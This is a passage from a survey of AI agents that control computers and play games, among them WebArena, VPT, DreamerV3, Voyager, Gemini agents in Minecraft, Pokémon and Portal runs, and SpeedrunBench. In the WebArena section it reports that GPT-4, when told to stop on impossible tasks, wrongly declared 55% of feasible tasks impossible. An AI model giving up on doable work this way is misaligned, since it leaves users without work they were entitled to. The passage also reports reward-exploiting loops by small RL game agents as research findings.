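*A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, by Google researchers, showed that an agent could do many tasks without any demonstrations by learning from its own failed attempts. The agent often outperformed earlier ones on easier tasks and roughly matched them on harder ones.

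### The effect of pretraining on screenshots

Prompted agents differ from agents trained from scratch in many ways besides pretraining, including their size and the form of their input. In *From Pixels to UI Actions*, Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of pretraining on its own. Their agent, pix2act, has 282 million weights, far fewer than GPT-3. It receives only a screenshot, with the instruction drawn at the top, and produces ordinary mouse and keyboard actions.

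The network was pretrained on screenshots instead of plain text. It learned to reconstruct a simplified version of a web page's code from a screenshot with parts hidden. To do this well, it has to read the text in the image and learn how buttons, menus and forms usually fit together.

The researchers then trained two copies of the network by behavioural cloning on the same human demonstrations, one starting with the pretrained weights and the other with random weights. Scores are out of 100.

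| Test | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++, 59 tasks | 17.1 | 66.5 |
| WebShop | 1.1 | 46.7 |
| Nine MiniWoB++ tasks left out of training | 7.6 | 28.3 |

Roughly 900,000 demonstrations on MiniWoB++ did not make up for the lack of pretraining. On WebShop, with only 1,012 demonstrations, the network that started from random weights learned almost nothing. Pretraining also helped on the nine tasks omitted from training, though the agent's score of 28.3 was still far below the 65.5 it scored when its training included them.

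The WebShop figures are average rewards, not success rates. Simply buying the first search result earns 45.6. The pretrained pix2act did barely better, although its task was harder because it had to find and click everything in a picture.

Pretrained agents also needed practice. Shaw and his co-authors had their agent try different sequences of actions on MiniWoB++, kept the successful ones, and trained it on them. Two rounds of this raised the score from 66.5 to 96.2, above the average for people. The method required tasks that could be restarted and that gave a reward, which ordinary websites do not provide.

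### Simplified pages and realistic ones

ReAct and RCI were tested in environments that made web tasks easier. ALFWorld is entirely text. WebShop's "simple" mode removes most of the page's code and offers only two kinds of action, searching and choosing a button. RCI received the complete code of miniature pages and clicked on elements by name instead of finding them on a screen. Shaw and colleagues point out that even when a real program exposes its code, the code may not match what appears on screen.

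This objection does not undermine the comparisons with earlier agents, because the trained WebShop agents used the same simple mode as ReAct, and workflow-guided exploration and QWeb had also selected page elements directly. Simplified pages can also be useful outside the simulation. The WebShop researchers wrote a small program to convert real Amazon and eBay pages into their format. Their imitation agent succeeded on 27% of 100 requests on Amazon and 21% on eBay, close to its rate in the simulation.

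The objection does limit how far these results apply to ordinary websites, which have longer pages, more kinds of action and less predictable tasks. In July 2023, *WebArena* tested prompted agents under more realistic conditions. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University built working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and an online store's management system, filled them with data from real sites, and added a map, a calculator and a copy of Wikipedia. In one of the 812 tasks, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on the map, and write the route into a file in a software project. Programs check the result, for example whether a post has appeared in the right forum.

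The agents received the accessibility tree, two examples and a list of permitted actions. GPT-4 did best, completing 14.4% of tasks when it wrote out its reasoning before each action. Five computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample of 170 tasks, averaging 110 seconds per task. *WebATLAS* (2025) treats the students' score as evidence that many tasks are impossible, and uses a smaller set of 165 checked tasks instead. The original developers attributed half of the students' failures to misread instructions and incomplete work. Either way, faulty tasks cannot account for most of the gap between GPT-4 and the students.

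Written reasoning helped much less on WebArena than it had on WebShop, raising GPT-3.5's success rate from 6.4% to 8.7%. Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the site does not list, so the developers told the agents in the prompt to stop if a task could not be done. With this instruction, GPT-4 declared 55% of the feasible tasks impossible. Removing it raised GPT-4's overall success rate from 11.7% to 14.4%, although the model then recognised fewer of the impossible tasks.

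GPT-4 was also inconsistent on tasks of the same kind. The developers wrote most of the instructions as templates with blanks to fill in, and GPT-4 succeeded on every version for only 4 of the 61 templates in their analysis. Copying one named software project takes a few clicks, while copying every project that belongs to Facebook requires the agent to repeat those clicks and track which projects remain. Errors accumulate over such a sequence, so an agent that is 95% accurate per step and cannot recover from mistakes would complete a 30-step task only about 21% of the time.

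## Minecraft: four ways to build a player

Minecraft puts the player in a randomly generated 3D world of blocks, with no equipment and no set goal. Players break blocks to collect materials, then craft the materials into tools that can break harder blocks. Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player has to obtain 11 other kinds of item, from a wooden log to an iron pickaxe, before mining one. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Every world is different, so an agent cannot memorise a route.

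Researchers have built Minecraft players by cloning human play, by reinforcement learning from scratch, and by prompting language models to write programs. Not all the agents used the same controls, which makes their results hard to compare.

### VPT: inferring key presses from videos

People have posted hundreds of thousands of hours of Minecraft play online. The videos show the screen but not the keys pressed, and behavioural cloning needs both. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained a separate network to fill in the missing actions (*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, 2022).

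They first paid people to play for 1,962 hours while software recorded every key press and mouse movement. On these recordings they trained an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action at each moment of a video. It has an easier job than a policy, because it also receives the frames that come afterwards:

$$\text{policy: } \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad \text{inverse dynamics model: } p(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$$

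Here o is a frame, a is an action, t is the current moment and T is the end of the clip. A policy has to predict what the player intends to do next. The inverse dynamics model can infer an action from later frames, since a view that swings left in the next frame means the player moved the mouse left. On recordings not used in its training, it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours of paid play would have been enough to train it.

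A web search produced about 270,000 hours of video. The researchers removed segments with overlays, such as the player's face, and segments from other versions of the game. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining 70,000 hours, and the researchers trained a policy with half a billion weights to imitate the labelled play. Training took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

The cloned policy could chop down trees, swim and hunt animals. It occasionally made a crafting table, the workbench that most tools require, averaging 0.19 per hour of play compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

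VPT received only screen images and acted 20 times a second through ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, even to drag items around in menus. These controls make learning by trial and error very hard. A player already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to get one log. A random policy that attacks half the time would manage this about once in 2⁶⁰ (roughly 10¹⁸) attempts.

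Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, rewarding them for each item along the way. Training lasted about 1.3 million episodes, or about 22 years of play. The outcome depended almost entirely on the starting policy.

| Starting policy | Total reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves; never reliably collected logs |
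| Cloned from the 70,000 hours of video | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but not smelting iron |
| The same, with further cloning on videos of the early game | About 25 | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

People given the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best agent made iron pickaxes and found diamonds more often than people did, but made diamond pickaxes less often.

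Reinforcement learning mainly strengthened behaviours that the cloned policy already showed occasionally. The middle agent probably failed to smelt iron because its starting policy almost never did so, even with the right materials, which left too few successes to learn from. The researchers also penalised the agent for departing from the cloned policy, as AlphaStar's developers had done. Without the penalty, progress stalled at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables after about 100,000 episodes. While learning to chop wood, the agent probably lost the ability to do later steps that had not yet earned a reward.

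VPT could not take requests. Baker and colleagues tried training it on the videos' captions as well, which made it only weakly steerable.

### DreamerV3: practising in a learned model of the game

DreamerV3 started from random weights and used no recordings of people. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*, describe an agent that does most of its practice inside a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do. The agent repeats four steps:

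1. It plays the real game and stores what happens, as DQN did.
2. The world model compresses each stored observation into a short code. It learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also has to rebuild the original image from the code, which keeps the code from losing important details.
3. Starting from a stored moment, a second network, the actor, chooses actions, and the world model predicts their results for about 15 steps without running the game.
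4. A third network, the critic, estimates the return that will follow each predicted situation. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate.

The critic learns from a target that the agent calculates for each predicted step:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

Here r is the predicted reward, and c is 1 if the model predicts that the episode continues and 0 if it ends. v is the critic's estimate, and λ is 0.95. Each target is the immediate reward plus a discounted mixture of the next step's target (95%) and the critic's estimate (5%). At the last predicted step, the target is the critic's estimate, and the calculation works backwards from there.

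Fifteen steps are only three quarters of a second of play, so the critic has to estimate all later rewards. A diamond 20 minutes away has almost no effect on that estimate, because DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 shrinks a reward 24,000 steps in the future to about 5 × 10⁻³² of its value. Instead of rewarding only the diamond, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for the first of each of the 12 items leading up to and including it. DreamerV3 used no human data, but people who knew the game chose these milestones.

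The earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), lists how the environment differed from the ordinary game:

- Blocks broke faster, because an agent that chooses actions partly at random can hardly hold a button down for long enough.
- The agent crafted an item with a single command instead of dragging materials around a menu.
- The software held the jump key down for 200 milliseconds, because a single step was too short to trigger a jump.
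- Episodes no longer ended when the agent broke diamond ore, which had often happened before it could pick up the diamond.

The game also gave the agent the count of every item it carried, the item in its hand, and its health, hunger and breath, in addition to an image of only 64 by 64 pixels. VPT had to read such information from the screen.

Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each. At 20 steps a second, this is about 58 days of play, although the preprint gives about 100 days. Each agent trained for about nine days on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running at once. All ten found at least one diamond. Three other reinforcement-learning methods, including PPO and Rainbow, never found one, though some got as far as the iron pickaxe.

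But finding a diamond at least once during training is a weak test of skill. At the end of training, the agents obtained diamonds in 0.4% of episodes. VPT obtained them in almost 20%, with shorter episodes and harder controls, but it was trained to imitate 70,000 hours of human play.

A later agent, Dreamer 4, combined parts of both approaches. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it entirely on a fixed set of recorded experience, with no play in the real game. They chose this restriction because robots face a similar one, since a half-trained robot cannot safely practise in the real world. When tested in the game, Dreamer 4 worked from raw images and used a mouse and keyboard, as VPT did, and was guided by a sequence of task prompts. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way.

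### Voyager: writing programs instead of pressing keys

In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to play Minecraft without training it. The available version of GPT-4 could not accept images, so the harness described the game in text, including the player's position, health and inventory and the blocks and creatures nearby. GPT-4 replied with JavaScript programs that called Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters. In these programs, walking to a place, digging up a block and crafting an item each take one command.

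Voyager worked in a cycle:

1. GPT-4 proposed a task that was new but not too hard, given what the player had and which tasks had already succeeded or failed. Its overall instruction was to discover as many different things as possible.
2. The harness searched a library of earlier programs for the five most relevant ones and put them in the prompt.
3. GPT-4 wrote a program, and the harness ran it and returned the results, including any error.
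4. A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete and, if not, suggested a correction. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.
5. If the program worked, the harness added it to the library with a description, so that later programs could call it.

In one example, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe". The error message showed that the game has no such item, so GPT-4 rewrote the program to craft a wooden axe from acacia planks. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would have received no reward for the failed attempt and no message explaining why it failed.

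Voyager learned by adding programs to its library, without changing GPT-4's weights. People can read these programs, and adding a new one does not overwrite the others, whereas VPT lost skills as it learned.

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three other ways of prompting GPT-4. These were ReAct, Reflexion (which adds written reflections on failures to ReAct) and AutoGPT (which divides a goal into smaller ones). They ran each method three times, with up to 160 rounds of prompting per run. The table gives the average number of rounds each method needed to make its first tool of each material.

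| Method | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

Voyager also found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other methods. This doesn't show that ReAct cannot play Minecraft, because ReAct was designed for text tasks with a clear goal, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to a test whose goal was discovery. Replacing Voyager's component for choosing sensible tasks with a random order of tasks reduced the number of items it found by 93%, and removing its check for success reduced the number by 73%. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

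The library mattered less at first, as the table shows, than on later tasks. The researchers put the player in a new world with an empty inventory and asked for a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager got each item in all three attempts. Without the library it failed once, on the pickaxe, and usually took longer. AutoGPT failed every time on its own, but with Voyager's library it completed three of the four tasks at least once.

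GPT-4's knowledge of the game was useful but unreliable. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The check for success could also fail, and in one case did not recognise that having spider string meant the player had killed a spider. Voyager could build a house only when a person looked at the result and described what was wrong.

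### Four Gemini agents against the Ender Dragon

Minecraft has no required ending, but players usually count killing the Ender Dragon as finishing it. In a Scientific American article on DreamerV3, Jeff Clune, a researcher who had worked on VPT, called the dragon an even bigger target than diamonds. To reach it, a player has to enter another dimension, the Nether, and collect materials from its monsters to make Eyes of Ender. The player then has to find an underground stronghold and use the eyes to open a portal to the End, where ten crystals on tall pillars keep healing the dragon.

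In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a team of four agents had done this in 27 hours and 14 minutes. Each was a copy of the company's general-purpose coding agent, running on Gemini 4 Argon. The agents received one paragraph about the game, which gave the goal and left them to divide the work (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). Like Voyager, they wrote programs for Mineflayer and read the resulting text, but they started without a component for choosing tasks or a ready-made library of skills. They had general instructions to build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory, and they could talk through the game's chat.

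The agents settled into roles within the first quarter of an hour, and opened a portal to the Nether after 1 hour and 42 minutes. Collecting the Nether materials took much longer, partly because one agent burned to death while carrying them. To find the stronghold, the same agent later used the fact that a thrown Eye of Ender flies towards it. It threw two eyes from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines met:

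$$P_1 + t_1 u_1 = P_2 + t_2 u_2$$

Here P is the position of each throw, u is the direction of flight and t is the distance in that direction. The map has two coordinates, so this gives two equations for the two unknown distances. The lines crossed about 1,280 blocks from the first throw and only 43 blocks from the portal room.

The fight in the End took nearly 14 of the 27 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. They had read its health and behaviour from the game's data, but one agent pointed out that the crystals were healing it only about 21 hours into the run. The same agent worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt beside each pillar. The team destroyed all ten over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes, and killed the dragon 39 minutes later. The crystals are a well-known part of the fight, so Gemini had almost certainly learned about them in pretraining, but the agents were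 slow to use that knowledge.

By the end, the agents had written 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and had died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per player. The team recovered from these failures because a player who dies loses its items but not its progress, and because the agents shared what they learned. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting command and told them how to avoid it. All four agents used a function containing the fix, in 655 programs altogether. When another agent drowned while carrying all 12 eyes, two agents sent a third the exact location of the eyes and the time they would vanish, and the third retrieved them with two and a half minutes to spare.

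The run used about 1.35 billion input tokens (pieces of text) and 16 million output tokens. Faldor and colleagues put the cost at about $520 at the model's introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard price.

It was a single run, so the success rate is unknown. It was also on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player. Language-model agents had already killed the dragon in two hobby projects the previous month, which Faldor and colleagues cite. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other used a known world and the Peaceful setting. DeepMind's agents had no tools made for this task beyond the standard library, and they played in a random world.

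### Programs and pixels

The four projects gave their agents different versions of the same game.

| | Input | Actions | Human knowledge at the start | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Screen images | Mouse and keyboard | 70,000 hours of video, 1,962 hours of recorded play, rewards for chosen items | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| DreamerV3 | Small images, item counts, health | Simplified game controls | Rewards for 12 chosen items | Diamonds in all ten training runs, but in 0.4% of episodes |
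| Voyager | Text | Programs | GPT-4's pretraining, plus written prompts and basic functions | Diamond tool in one run of three |
| Gemini 4 team | Text | Programs | Gemini's pretraining | Ender Dragon killed in one run |

Agents that write programs avoid much of the difficulty that VPT faced. The Gemini agents' median program ran for 33.5 seconds, as long as 670 of VPT's steps. At that length, 20 minutes of play takes about 36 programs instead of 24,000 actions, so the agent has far fewer chances to make an error. The command to dig a block holds the button down for as long as necessary, and Mineflayer's route planner steers around obstacles.

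Mineflayer also gives the agent information that no player has. It lists nearby blocks, including ore hidden behind solid rock, and even the dragon's internal state. VPT had to learn how to search for diamonds, and developed efficient digging patterns, whereas an agent with Mineflayer can look up the nearest ore. For this reason, Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with agents that play from pixels. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from pixels remains much harder. The computer scientist Julian Togelius, commenting on SIMA 2, which plays 3D games from pixels, called real-time play from images alone "hard mode", according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

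Speed also matters because the game keeps running while the model thinks. Each Gemini player had a program running only about 40% of the time, and monsters could attack during the rest, which probably contributed to the number of deaths.

The effect of the input is easier to measure when the model and the game stay the same. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Craftax, a survival game with nine floors to explore. The model chose one action at a time and could not write programs. It earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with a grid of text symbols that preserved the layout of the map, 3.7% with images, and 0.3% with the game's original text description. Text is therefore not always easier than pixels. The original description may have led to the lowest score because the model had to reconstruct the map from coordinates.

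These are averages of only five episodes. The choice of model can matter as much as the format. With the symbol grid and the highest reasoning setting, Sol averaged 15.8%, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 51.4% in a single episode.

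## Pokémon Red and Portal: reward-trained players and language models on long games

Pokémon Red (1996) is a Game Boy role-playing game in which the player catches and trains creatures and uses them in turn-based battles. To finish it, the player has to beat eight gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge, and then the champion. A first-time player takes about 25 hours to finish the game. The hard part is finding the way, remembering what characters have said and doing things in the right order. Quick reactions hardly matter, because battles wait for the player's choice. Small networks trained by reward and large language models have both played the game, though usually with help that human players don't get.

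### Rewards for a game without a score

Pokémon Red has no running score, so researchers have to write the reward themselves. Peter Whidden, a software engineer in Seattle, trained an agent this way and described it in a 2023 video that drew more than 7.5 million views. His agents had played over 50,000 hours of the game, according to HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours*.

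In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, which Whidden co-wrote, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) used a network with 2 million weights, about an eightieth of the size of OpenAI Five. The network received a shrunken grey image of the screen, the two images before it, a small map of the places it had already visited, the health and level of its creatures, and a list of completed events. It pressed one of seven buttons every 24 frames, or about 2.5 times a second. They trained it with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, using a reward with four parts.

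| Part | Amount | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 for each one, such as beating a trainer | Following the story |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each new position in the episode | Leaving the first town |
| Healing | 2.5 times the fraction of a creature's health restored | Keeping the team alive |
| Levels | 0.5 per level up to a team total of 22, then 0.125 | Training, but not endlessly |

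The reward amounts were hard to balance. Without the navigation reward, the agent visited 35 positions on average and reached no milestone. With ten times the navigation reward, it avoided battles to save time for exploring and beat Brock, the first gym leader, in only 4% of episodes.

The healing reward led one agent to prolong its battles. Starting with Bulbasaur, which can drain an opponent's health, it learned to fight wild Zubats, which drain health too. Both sides kept recovering, so the battle went on almost indefinitely, and the agent earned a reward each time it healed. It healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 23 for skilled human players, and never reached the second gym's city. Agents in several other experiments fought near their starting point and went home to the player's mother, who heals the team for free.

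Removing the healing reward stopped this but usually made the agents worse. They no longer visited Pokémon Centers, which heal the team and set where the player restarts after a total defeat. Agents lost their whole team eight or nine times per episode, and each time they had to walk back from the first town.

Discounting caused another mistake. When the agent could choose its first creature, it always took Charmander, the worst choice against Brock. Charmander was one button press closer than Squirtle and two closer than Bulbasaur. The discount factor was 0.997, and the fight with Brock came more than 3,000 actions later:

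$$2 \times 0.997^{3000} \approx 0.0002$$

The reward of 2 for beating Brock was therefore worth about 0.0002 when the player chose its creature. Choosing a creature also earned a reward of 2, and getting that reward one action sooner was worth about 0.006, some 25 times as much.

The agents started after the opening parcel delivery, which requires backtracking, and the experiments covered about the first 20% of the game. The standard agent beat Brock in 99% of episodes, reached the second city in 85% and beat the second gym leader in 27%. It took about 25,300 actions to reach the second city, compared with 11,200 for the human players. No agent reached the third gym, where a small tree blocks the way. To pass, the player has to find the item that teaches a move named Cut, teach the move to a suitable creature, and use it from a menu while facing the tree, none of which the game requires earlier.

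Training can go wrong much earlier than this. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, trained an agent on only the opening minutes, from leaving the player's house to the first battle with a rival. They rewarded the agent for moving, so it paced between two tiles. It also pressed the A button or did nothing on about 60% of turns, and at one point it learned to save the game. Penalties for repetition reduced the share of episodes with such loops from 41.2% to 4.7%, but harsh penalties had made training collapse, so the researchers cut them to about a tenth. After 150,000 steps, the agent got out of the house in about 65% of episodes.

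### An agent that finished, with scripts

A separate project built on Whidden's work and trained a network of about 5 million weights that finished the game. Its developers list their many changes to the game in *The Environment*. They also started after the parcel errand and chose a first creature that can learn Cut. Software outside the network gave the player unlimited money, threw away unneeded items when the bag was full, and taught and used Surf, the move for crossing water. It also solved the boulder puzzles, played the flute that wakes sleeping creatures blocking the road, and closed an exit near the end of the game. In earlier versions, the software raised the creatures' abilities to the maximum and turned off random encounters.

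The network also received data from the game's memory that was not on the screen, including the current map's number and 2,560 markers for story events.

To keep training stable, the developers used a method they called swarming: whenever one copy of the agent reached a required objective, all the others loaded its saved game and continued from there. *The Swarm* explains that before this, copies in very different parts of the game produced data too varied to learn from, a problem that had troubled the developers for months. Swarming also makes exploration much easier, since only one copy has to reach each objective. However, the agents may not cope with situations outside the path they practised.

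The developers obtained winning runs with each script removed individually, but not yet a stable run with all of them removed. They were also unhappy with the rewards they gave for entering particular maps. In *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, they write that they don't know how to drop these rewards while the agent cannot understand the game's text. A person can learn where to go next from a character's dialogue, but this network processes the words only as pixels, so the developers had to translate the story into rewards.

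### Language models play the whole game

A language model can read the dialogue in Pokémon Red, and it has usually trained on descriptions of the game. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude model had earned the third badge, which requires using the move Cut, and later runs went further.

| Model | Game | Result | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, early 2025 | Red | A small part of the game | 35,000 actions |
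| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Finished | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Finished | 406.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | Red | Finished | 6,470 steps |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | FireRed, a remake of Red | Finished | Not reported |

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) point out in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that these runs are not comparable because the games, harnesses and ways of counting differed. Even the two Gemini runs are a poor comparison. According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the harness during the first run, changing it as problems appeared, and froze it for the second. The second run took half the time, but it also used a newer version of the model, so the harness may not account for the whole gain. Qué!'s *Claude Fable 5 es tan potente que se ha pasado Pokémon* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed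 on its own.

Karten and colleagues built a harness for Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series. It gives the model the screen image and the condition of the player's team, along with tools that find walking routes to a chosen place and look up stored knowledge. Separate calls to the model handle battles, gym puzzles, reflection on past mistakes, and checks on whether an objective is complete. A main call keeps the overall plan, and the harness condenses the record of earlier play when it grows too long.

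Without a harness, the models made practically no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had already failed or got stuck in a conversation. General coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI also did poorly as harnesses, because the models lost track of how far they had got. Some errors came from perception, such as misjudging the player's position or the number of steps to a door. Others came from pretraining, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro expected to need tea where its version of the game requires a soda. In battles, weaker models often followed a small mistake with more mistakes and lost when they could still have won.

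### How much the harness contributes

To measure the model's contribution, *Orak* (2025) tested twelve models on Pokémon Red and kept everything else the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, DeepSeek-R1 75.0, Claude 3.7 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9, while the other eight, mostly small models, scored zero. Adding the screen image to the text description left Gemini's score unchanged and raised GPT-4o's by less than three points, so most of the information came from text that the benchmark supplied.

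Karten and colleagues also found large differences between models using the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average to reach and beat Emerald's first gym leader, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes.

The harness can matter more than model size. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its own code to check proposed moves in simple games. With this check, it won 56.3% of its two-player matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. The check contains no strategy, which suggests that much of the larger model's disadvantage came from illegal moves.

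More recent models seem to need less specialised help. In October 2026, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues' *SpeedrunBench* tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 in OpenCode, a general coding harness, and all three earned the first badge in Pokémon Red or Blue. Karten and colleagues' result was for Emerald, so the comparison is loose. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), a study of agents that look for faults in games, offers similar evidence. Its agent could finish the test game in either of two general harnesses, though both offered the same tools.

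It can also be unclear which model deserves credit for finishing a game. In September 2026, a developer reported that Jev, a decision model that is not a language model, had finished Pokémon Red in under a week by choosing from lists of options. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 coached Jev through dead ends.

### GPT-6 Astra finishes Portal

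Portal is a 3D puzzle game in which the player opens two linked holes in walls, floors or ceilings and moves between them. Its publisher, Valve, allowed OpenAI to use it for Universe in 2016. No Universe agent is known to have finished it.

In September 2026, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Portal from start to finish. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the model received screenshots and the player character's position, and replied with a sequence of inputs. The harness paused the game while the model generated each reply, then ran the inputs. The model made 3,336 tool calls over about 24 hours, or one every 26 seconds. The run would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's list prices, about 17 cents per call, but CozyBlaze used a $200 subscription. With the pauses removed, the video lasts about two hours.

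The pause removed the need for fast reactions, and the position data removed some of the work of interpreting a 3D scene. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most benchmarks with several language-model agents in one game also pause it. The model still had to understand each room and plan a solution, though its training data probably included some of the solutions, because players have published many walkthroughs since Portal came out in 2007. This was a single run, and CozyBlaze said people should not treat it as a benchmark. Even so, no one trained the model on Portal's controls or wrote rewards for its puzzles.

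### From finishing a game to finishing it fast

Once several models can finish a game, completion no longer distinguishes them. SpeedrunBench instead measures how many frames models take to finish nine games or parts of games, and compares these counts with the records of speedrunners, people who compete to complete games in the shortest time.

The human record for the first badge in Pokémon is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames (44 minutes), GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140. The standard agent of Pleines and colleagues needed 5,587 actions, or about 134,000 frames, to beat Brock. That agent started later in the game, after the parcel errand, so Opus 5 was at least roughly as fast.

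Fujinuma and colleagues also let models write a complete list of button presses in advance, run it, and revise it up to 200 times. When the models started from Opus 5's Pokémon run, none improved it by more than 1%. They did much better on short levels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a route through the first level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, that took 1,918 frames. When it started from a slow route of 9,498 frames, it only reached 9,428, because it kept adjusting that route instead of looking for another. When it could test up to 200 versions per revision, it got the time down to 1,847 frames, within 7% of the record. In Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record after testing 220,000 versions over about 114 hours. This was trial and error on a scale closer to that of reinforcement learning, though the model's weights did not change.

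On average, even the best agent took more than twice as long as the record. To test whether models were relying on memorised games, the researchers also used Tuxemon, an open-source game similar to Pokémon. Every model produced a run that reached the first gym in Pokémon, but four of the ten never did so in Tuxemon. Both tests started from a working run, so these four models had broken a route that already worked. A model's rank on one game barely predicted its rank on the other (correlation −0.18).

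### Paying before play or during it

A reward-trained agent needs most of its resources during development. A training run took Pleines and colleagues about 36 hours, and a version with a memory took 24 days because they had to run it without a graphics processor. The project that finished the game needed between seven hours and a week. These are modest amounts of computing, and the larger requirement was the developers' time for designing rewards, finding exploits and writing scripts. The trained agent can play only this game, but it needs very little computing to run. According to *RL Algorithm and Policy*, the finished network takes up 20 megabytes, so it can play the game repeatedly on an ordinary computer.

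A language model needs almost no preparation for a particular game, apart from the harness. Pretraining it costs far more than training a network to play one game, but the developer spreads that cost over every use of the model. The user pays for each run, and a second run of Portal would cost about as much as the first unless the model could reuse its notes. Training a network makes more sense for playing one game thousands of times, and using a language model for trying many games once.

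The winning entry in a 2025 contest run by Karten and colleagues combined a language model with reinforcement learning. Teams had to beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible, and the game kept running while their agents chose their moves. The winning team, Heatz, had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each. The team then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning.

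| Player | Time | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 min | |
| Heatz | 40 min | Language model's scripts, then imitation and RL |
| Average human player | 1 h 22 min | |
| Best team using only a prompted language model | 1 h 29 min | Harness with route-finding |

A team that used only reinforcement learning came second, taking nearly twice as long as Heatz. Another team, Deepest, prompted a language model and needed only 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz, but came fifth because the model took so long to choose each action. Heatz had used its language model before the race, when the time it took did not count.

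## Computer-use agents: reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model

The Heatz team used a language model to prepare small networks for reinforcement learning. Developers of agents that operate ordinary software apply reinforcement learning to the language model itself. Such a model can already read a page, follow a written request and sometimes finish the task, so its early attempts include successes that reinforcement learning can build on.

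### World of Bits 2

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Three of its developers, Isa Fulford, Casey Chu and Edward Sun, described its training in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*.

The agent merged two earlier OpenAI products. Operator, released in January 2025, clicked and typed in a browser for tasks such as shopping, while Deep Research read long texts online and wrote reports. OpenAI had noticed people asking Operator for jobs that needed both abilities, such as researching a trip and then booking it. The agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, with a text-only browser, an ordinary browser and a terminal for typing commands. These tools share files, so the agent can download a table in the browser and analyse it in the terminal.

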